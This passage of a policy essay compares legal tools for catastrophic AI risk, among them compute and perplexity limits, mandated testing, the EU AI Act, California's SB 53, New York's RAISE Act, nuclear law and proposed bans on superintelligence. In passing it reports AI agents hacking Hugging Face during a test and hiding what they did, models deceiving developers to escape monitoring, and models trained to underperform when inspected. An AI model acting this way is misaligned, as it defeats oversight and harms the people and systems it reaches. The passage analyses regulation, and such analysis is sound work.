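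The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that act against their makers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make each gain in capability more dangerous.

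Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download and found that capability rose about 52 percent as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into other methods.

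Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep discovering better training methods during the pause. Thieves could steal these unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown would gain time and improving an imperfect standard would be easier than creating one from nothing. But they also want limits on research into better training methods.

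These are good reasons for companies to adopt the limit voluntarily, but weaker reasons to put it in a criminal statute. A company that wants to honour an agreement won't train its model to avoid the letter Z, but a statute has to restrain companies that would, and it must define cheating in advance. Larsen and colleagues doubt that the line between cheating and legitimate training is always clear. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss harder to compare.

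Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry him, but developers could manipulate the results. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability score, warns that developers can train models to do well on particular tests. A legal limit would instead tempt developers to train a model to do badly when an inspector tests it.

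Timing is another difficulty. A company can watch the loss during pretraining and stop at the limit, but it learns how capable the model is only after finishing it. A law could fairly forbid the company to use a model that turned out stronger than anybody expected, but it would be less fair to punish the company for training it.

Capability scores also lack a natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. If capability rose in proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. This is a bigger problem for a charge than for a limit, because officials setting a charge must decide how much to charge for each extra point, while a limit requires only a reliable way to tell which models are above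 it.

### Required tests and stated safeguards

Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to release a model before running certain tests on it and giving the results to a regulator. An inspector can check compliance from documents and computer records without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The rule would also weaken the incentive Ramakrishnan described, because a company could no longer avoid bad results by not testing.

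A company might evade the rule by testing carelessly or by calling a new model an update to an old one. It could also use the model internally without releasing it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. The duty to test should therefore begin before a company gives a model access to the internet or lets it work unsupervised.

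A rule requiring companies to test models before release would mostly delay useful work rather than prevent it, but a small company might be unable to afford the tests. Lawmakers could therefore exempt models that use very little compute. A larger weakness is that a company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway. Requiring models to pass the tests would prevent this, but officials would then have to decide how much capability is too much.

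Another approach is to punish companies that fail to maintain a safeguard they say they have. Suppose a developer states that nobody can copy its most capable model without the approval of two senior employees. An inspector can check whether anyone has copied it without both approvals. A promise to keep the model "adequately secure" would be much harder to enforce.

This rule stops almost no useful work, but it may discourage companies from making ambitious promises. Coffee predicted that if the state regularly prosecuted people for breaking the ethical standards of bar associations and similar groups, the groups would soon adopt less demanding standards. An AI developer that now promises reviews by three outside teams might promise only one if missing a review could send somebody to prison.

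Regulators could require every company to make a minimum set of promises. Breaking one of these could carry a heavy penalty, while breaking a voluntary promise could carry a lighter penalty or only require the company to tell the public. Companies would still be cautious about promising more than the minimum.

### What to leave out of the criminal law

Coffee's warning is part of a wider argument against using criminal law to enforce every useful rule. He wrote in 1992 that Congress commonly made any wilful breach of a federal agency's rules a felony, and cited an estimate that more than 300,000 regulations carried criminal penalties. The same provisions could punish both fraud and technical breaches of stock market rules.

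Coffee thinks a society can condemn only so many kinds of conduct before a conviction loses its meaning. If an AI executive could become a felon either for filing a report late or for falsifying a weapons test, the public would learn little from the word "felon" about what he had done. Coffee would therefore replace criminal penalties for technical breaches with civil ones. He would keep criminal law for serious wrongs such as wilful fraud, bribery and reckless endangerment, and require proof that the defendant was morally to blame.

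But civil penalties can be unfair too. Agencies often bring civil cases before their own judges, with looser rules of evidence and a lower standard of proof. Coffee cites a review of 62 such cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the judges sided with the agency 58 times. He wants defendants to have at least some of the protections of a criminal trial when a civil penalty is large enough to prohibit conduct, as a $60 billion fine for a missing AI safeguard would be.

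Building AI has social value, so under Coffee's test it should not be a crime. Applied strictly, however, the test would also exempt some conduct that nearly everyone wants to punish, because that conduct has some value too. Drunk driving gets people home, and leaving out the $30 billion safeguard saves labour and materials.

The case for forbidding a dangerous act is stronger when people could get the same benefit without it. A drunk person can take a taxi instead of driving, and a developer can usually test its model before releasing it. This is easier to judge when the act is described narrowly. A ban on training powerful models would cover a great deal of valuable work, while a ban on hiding failed safety tests from inspectors would cover almost none.

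On this test, deceiving inspectors is the clearest candidate for a criminal offence. Knowingly releasing a model without the required tests is also a reasonable candidate, provided the law lists the tests. An engineer who exceeds a compute limit because of an arithmetic mistake should face a civil penalty at most. A law that made it a crime to build an "unreasonably dangerous" system would be a poor one, because developers could not know in advance whether a jury would agree with their judgement. Civil courts could still apply that standard when deciding who should pay for an accident.

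### The smallpox comparison

American law already has a near-absolute ban on one catastrophic danger. Section 175c of title 18 of the United States Code prohibits knowingly making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using the smallpox virus. The only exception is for work done by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or under the Secretary's authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison, or 30 years for anyone who uses the virus or possesses it and threatens to use it. If someone dies as a result, the sentence is life. Offenders may also be fined up to $2 million.

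This offence has most of the features that the argument about AI supports. It applies before anyone has suffered harm, relies on prison more than on fines, and does not require a court to put a monetary value on the harm from an epidemic. It also has a clear boundary. The definition covers viruses that can cause human smallpox and derivatives of the main strain that contain more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence.

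Society loses very little from the smallpox ban, because the disease no longer infects anyone and an exception covers the few scientists who have a good reason to handle the virus. By contrast, the same AI model might help one person design a medicine and another design a poison, and its code has no counterpart to the smallpox gene sequence that a ban could specify.

The comparison works better for a narrow part of AI, such as models trained specifically to design deadlier viruses. These would have few legitimate users, and lawmakers could allow authorised laboratories to work with them. Officials would still need a way to distinguish them from models for designing vaccines, which may require much of the same knowledge.

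### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and with developers keeping control. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

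Supporters of a ban have a strong case, because damages would be useless after human extinction. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, nobody would have a chance to learn from it. A ban also leaves most existing uses of AI alone.

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to define because nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists. The law would have to use compute, perplexity or another substitute, with the weaknesses of that measure. Lawmakers could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they fear, but a wider margin would block a larger number of useful systems. They could also forbid companies to try to build superintelligence. A violation would be easy to prove against a company that had announced this aim, but other companies would stop announcing it.

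Opponents of prohibition emphasise the benefits of AI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail, and that the advantages of superintelligence were too large to give up easily. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than lose control of it, but they do not oppose further progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and mentions faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks.

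A temporary ban delays these benefits. Suppose superintelligence would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a ban delayed it by five years. Five million people, about 0.06 percent of the world's population, would die because of the delay. The ban would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the original risk is 5 percent will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but someone who thinks it is one in a million will not, because even removing the whole risk would save only about 8,000 expected lives.

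The calculation also assumes that the ban reduces the risk, but it may not if development moves abroad. Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 1 percent risk of extinction, and a less careful foreign company would do so with a 2 percent risk. If a ban stops the first company and the second takes its place, the risk doubles. The ban therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of the second company taking over is below 50 percent. Supporters can reply that this is a reason for an international agreement, which makes the details of enforcement important.

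A ban could also interfere with safety research. Researchers need capable models to find out how such models fail, and they sometimes train one to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception. A broad law might make this work a crime, or frighten universities and companies into avoiding it. Lawmakers could copy the exception in the smallpox law and let approved laboratories continue under supervision. But companies that wanted to build more capable systems would have a strong incentive to claim the exception, since much of the work is the same.

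## Prices, bans and criminal offences in AI law

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States let companies build powerful models, require them to assess the dangers and disclose what they find, and fine them if they don't. None charges a developer in advance for the risk of a catastrophe, so the nearest thing to a price is still the damages a court might award after an accident.

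| Law | Main requirement | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Do not sell or use AI for certain purposes | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger | February 2025 (fines from August 2025) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
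| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. The bans carry large fines, but they concern how people use AI on each other, and none forbids building a system that might cause mass death.

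The Act deals with that danger through its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no prison sentences, but the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it has another option when a fine would be too weak.

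A duty to reduce systemic risks leaves open how much reduction is enough. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, so the code sets much of the line between permitted and forbidden conduct.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously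 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

In California, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must also follow its own plan, so California already punishes companies that fail to maintain the safeguards they say they have. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

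But the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise in its plan. A company can remove a safeguard it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the revised plan and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

The first serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards this as a mistake. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour and shows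 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown switches. The state has also created a voluntary system of approved auditors. Moses explains that an audit will be relevant to a company's liability in a later lawsuit but will not settle the question. Audits could slightly strengthen the incentive to take care that damages create, because they would help a careful company prove that it had been careful.

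New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Cooter and Siegel treat a higher penalty for repeat violations as one sign that a payment is a sanction and not a tax.

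The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. No large developer may build or operate an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials could not use it to refuse a dangerous model, as they might with a licence.

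Large developers must also share the cost of the office that administers the law. This payment is formally a price, because developers owe it for conduct the law permits. But it gives them no reason to be careful, since a company that halves the risk from its models still pays the same share.

### Fines compared with revenue

Unlike the American fines, the European fines rise with a company's revenue. The table compares the largest fines for a single violation of the rules on advanced models. The highest revenue in the table is roughly what Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2025.

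| Annual revenue | California, or New York for a first violation | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2 percent) | €15 million |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005 percent) | $600 million (3 percent) |
| $400 billion | $1 million (0.00025 percent) | $12 billion (3 percent) |

Suppose a company with $400 billion in annual revenue publishes a plan that promises a $50 million test for dangerous faults, and has an even chance of being caught if it skips the test. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company. California's maximum is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 80 seconds, while Europe's maximum is easily large enough. Neither would deter it from skipping the $30 billion safeguard from the earlier sections, which would require a fine above $60 billion at the same odds of being caught.

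Someone who obeyed the law only when it was profitable would therefore treat California's fine as a small fee. State prosecutors could multiply the fine by finding several violations, and public knowledge of a breach might also frighten customers or help a victim win a lawsuit. But most of the law's effect probably depends on companies that want to comply or protect their reputations.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, so that lawmakers neither fix bad rules in place too early nor act too late. On this view, a small fine for a missing report may be enough as a first step. A false report is more serious because later rules will depend on the evidence, but SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum fine for both.

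### Federal orders without a licensing law

The US government blocked AI models in 2026 without an AI safety statute. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice.

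The withdrawal cost far more than any fine under the state laws could. If the two models earned $10 billion a year, 19 days without them would cost about $520 million, or 520 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Wilfully breaching such an order can also lead to 20 years in prison under American export controls, so a government can use the threat of prison in AI policy without creating a specific AI crime.

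The order worked quickly and did not require officials to put a value on any harm. But the government had not published a rule in advance on which models it would stop. Coffee's demand for fair warning applies here, even though nobody was prosecuted. A developer cannot build the right safeguards if it doesn't know what officials want, and officials with this much discretion could favour one company over another.

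Anthropic's draft legislation, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October, would go to the other extreme. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

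Court review would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a requirement that the risk be "imminent" could exclude some very dangerous models, such as one that might help somebody make a biological weapon in the next two years. A law could also let courts block a model because the company skipped a test, which would be much easier to prove than an imminent risk.

### A lawsuit to stop development

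On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

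The suit seeks a prohibition because a price would be of little use to the plaintiffs. The catastrophe they fear has not happened, so a court has no loss to measure, and if it did happen, there might be no court to hear the case. California's unfair competition law also does not let private plaintiffs collect damages. They can seek only restitution, the return of what the defendant took from them, or an injunction, an order to stop.

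If a court awarded damages, the companies could pay and continue. An injunction would require them to stop, no matter how much they were willing to pay, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed it could go to jail for contempt of court. The plaintiffs' lawsuit could therefore lead to a nonmonetary punishment without a new criminal statute.

Private plaintiffs face serious obstacles under this law. They must normally show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, which is hard when they are complaining about a future disaster. The judge would also have to decide which AI development to forbid, with less technical help than a regulator has and evidence only from the parties. An order against five companies would not bind their competitors.

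### A bill that would imprison developers

None of the California, New York and EU laws described above would imprison a developer for creating a catastrophic risk, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, would. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the bill would permanently forbid building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

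*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get around the ban or the pause. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves a company or ends its right to do business. The summary does not specify a mental state, but American courts would probably require one because the sentence is so long, and an attempt normally requires intent.

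Sanders and Casar compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but sets a minimum of 25 years for possessing smallpox or making an atomic weapon without authority.

This bill follows the argument for nonmonetary punishment more closely than any other current proposal. It bans the activity without requiring an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost, and it punishes violations with prison and corporate dissolution. It also applies before any harm occurs, so enforcement would not depend on courts surviving a disaster.

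Its weakness is how it defines superintelligence. The summary's first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet this definition. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but no one can test for it both fully and safely.

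The pause has a clearer limit, but training compute is a poor threshold for defining a crime. The pause would also last until the department was staffed, so it could become permanent without a vote if Congress never funded enough employees.

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September and cited the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing. At the time, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would attract. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

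### How nuclear law combines prices and sanctions

American nuclear law combines licensing, criminal penalties and liability. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may operate a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant to shut down. It can also impose civil fines of about $370,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone broke the rules deliberately.

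Criminal penalties apply to wilful violations. Wilfully running a reactor without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, and wilfully breaking the NRC's main safety rules carries up to two. Employees of firms that build reactors or supply their parts can also go to prison for up to two years if they knowingly and wilfully break a rule in a way that seriously weakens an important component, or could have done so if nobody had noticed. Prosecutors do not have to show that the reactor leaked or that anyone was hurt.

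The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how this works in practice. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was injured. The operator had earlier persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let the plant keep running past a deadline for inspecting the lid. In 2006, it agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. Juries later convicted an engineer and a manager who had worked on those statements, but neither went to prison.

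The case supports using criminal law against deception, because the inspectors would have acted sooner if they had known the truth. It also gives reason to doubt that offenders often go to prison, even when the danger is nuclear and the evidence is good enough to convict them.

The third part of the system is liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress has extended to 2065. If an accident costs more than the plant's $500 million of private insurance, the owners of all the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. These contributions provide a second layer of up to $15.8 billion. The companies owe nothing above the combined total of about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

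This arrangement is better at compensating victims than at making the responsible company careful. If an accident does $100 billion of damage, the owner of the damaged reactor contributes $166 million, the same as the owner of every other reactor and less than 0.2 percent of the harm. It also loses an expensive plant, but it would lose that without any liability law. The price is therefore far too low to deter carelessness by itself, and the system relies mostly on licences, inspections and penalties for safety.

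Pooling liability gives each reactor owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. AI companies might do the same if they all had to pay for an accident at one of them. With five developers in the pool instead of 95 reactors, each would have to contribute about $3.2 billion to raise $15.8 billion. The largest could pay that, but the whole pool would cover less than 0.1 percent of a $20 trillion disaster.

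Nuclear regulators also have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Engineers understand how reactors fail, and a reactor can't be copied as easily as an AI model. However, critics blame strict licensing for part of the delay and cost of new American reactors, and where coal plants ran instead, their smoke killed people. Licensing AI could similarly prevent some harms while prolonging others that AI would have reduced.

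### Liability with compulsory insurance

A legislature that wanted to keep prices could make developers liable for all the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance. Weil and Trout favour versions of this design. The design rests on the first, third and fourth steps of the argument: a price has to match the harm, a catastrophe would cost more than a developer could pay, and the developer's incentive is therefore too weak. Its aim is to correct the price rather than abandon it. It does not need the second step, because a payment can encourage care without compensating for the loss.

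With compulsory insurance, officials do not have to decide which safeguards a company should install. But some developers would rather save the premium, so the law must still prohibit operating without cover and punish developers that break the rule. Nuclear law makes insurance a condition of the licence. An inspector can check an insurance certificate far more easily than the safety of a model, so the rule is unusually simple to enforce.

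Its main weakness is that insurers cannot cover the disasters that matter most, so it suits accidents that are large but survivable. To address extinction, it would need the state to charge for the risk.

### A licence, with prison for knowing breach

The law could instead forbid training or releasing the most advanced models without a licence, attach conditions to the licence, and imprison people who knowingly break them. This design relies on the third to sixth steps of the argument. It treats damages as too weak, sets penalties at the level needed to deter, and uses prison where a fine might fail. It also relies on the unstated premise that lawmakers can say what developers must do.

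That premise is the design's main weakness. A regulator could set narrow conditions that inspectors can check, such as running listed tests and stopping when ordered, but a company could meet them all and still build something nobody can control.

Even good licence conditions take time to check. If a model would bring society benefits of $40 billion a year, a six-month licensing delay costs $20 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the checks reduce the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a very capable new system but not for a slightly improved version of an old one, so a sensible licensing law would let small changes through quickly.

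Making knowledge an element of a criminal offence protects engineers who make honest mistakes. It also tempts senior managers to avoid learning about problems, so that prosecutors cannot prove that they knew. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is also hard to prove.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful. As a partial solution, an AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that the company had run every required test and installed every required safeguard, which would give the executive a strong reason to ask whether it had done so before signing.

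Prosecutors would also need witnesses. SB 53 already forbids developers to punish employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such problems internally. These protections do not cover every engineer who might notice a missing safeguard, but a licensing law could extend them.

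### Strict liability offences

The third design would convict a developer if its system escaped control or created a grave danger to society, even without proof that anyone was at fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes this for systemic risks, which it describes as cumulative and irreversible harms that can spread through society. Because such harms affect everyone, the paper treats them as wrongs against the state as well as against individual victims.

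The proposal responds to a gap in existing law. The paper assesses whether the user, the agent, the developer or a person hired by the agent would be liable in each of five situations where an AI agent commits or organises a crime. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who orders the crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or should have foreseen, and in nine the party escapes liability. This count somewhat overstates the gap, because at least four of the nine are AI agents, which no court can punish. Even so, the answers show that a developer could often reply that it neither intended nor foresaw the crime.

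Strict criminal liability is based on the view that payment after the harm is not enough and that the law should condemn the conduct. Its advantage is that lawmakers do not have to specify the right safeguards, because the developer is guilty if its system escapes, whatever it did to prevent that. Like a price, the offence leaves the choice of precautions to the developer.

The main weakness of the offence is that it punishes careful developers. Suppose 95 of 100 developers install a safeguard that leaves a 0.1 percent chance of escape, and the other five leave it out and run a 1 percent chance. About two-thirds of the developers convicted would have installed the safeguard. Modest fines might make that tolerable, as they do for chemical spills, but they would not deter a company that could save $30 billion. Prison would deter more but be much less fair. If the offence applies only once the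 system escapes, it may also come too late for the worst cases.

The paper proposes another way to convict companies, based on an idea in Australian law called systems intentionality. Under this idea, a court can infer a company's state of mind from the way it has organised its work. A developer that releases an agent with no serious testing, no safety standards and a poor safety culture could count as reckless even if no single manager was. Courts could then convict a company without finding one guilty person, and without convicting careful companies. This would not by itself justify imprisoning anyone, since the recklessness would belong to the organisation.

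### Extinction bounties

To solve the problem of detection, the website Extinction Bounties proposes enormous personal fines for people who develop unsafe or prohibited AI, with much of the money going to whoever exposes them. The proposal adapts the economist Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties, in which private bounty hunters bring offenders to court and insurers pay the fines. *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, an essay on the site, predicts that private insurers will appear quickly once the fines exist. An insurer can sell cover against a $1,000 fine for $10 a year only if fewer than 1 percent of its customers are fined each year, so it has a reason to vet them.

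Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests ordinary jail in place of whatever an offender still owes on the fine after losing everything else. It adds that software engineers might be able to work remotely from jail and pay off the debt. Hanson would require everyone to have insurance and jail people only for being uninsured. Extinction Bounties leaves open whether everyone should have to be insured, because most people will never do anything that could bring one of these fines.

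Extinction Bounties accepts the fifth step fully. It argues that fines far below even a low estimate of the social harm would deter people from building dangerous AI, because those able to build it have many other good careers. It accepts the sixth step only for people who run out of money. This is close to Shavell's advice to use fines before prison.

Paying informers could greatly reduce the fine needed to deter people from joining a forbidden project. Suppose an engineer gains $500,000 by joining. With a 2 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $25 million. If a large reward persuaded colleagues to report the project and raised the chance to 50 percent, a fine just above $1 million would be enough. A colleague is much more likely than an inspector to know that the project exists.

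Extinction Bounties says the definition of forbidden development can, and probably should, be left "a little fuzzy". This is the proposal's weakest point, because criminal law most needs precision when it defines an offence. Vagueness may deter dangerous work, but it would also deter researchers who study dangerous models to make them safer, and it would give bounty hunters a reason to accuse anyone rich enough to be worth suing.

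Insurance creates a second problem. If an insurer will pay an engineer's whole fine, the fine does little to deter him, unless the insurer can find out what he is working on and cancel his cover. His employer could also pay the premium. The people who went to jail would then mainly be those without insurance or a rich employer. A well-funded company is more likely to build the most dangerous system, yet it could keep its staff out of jail by paying.
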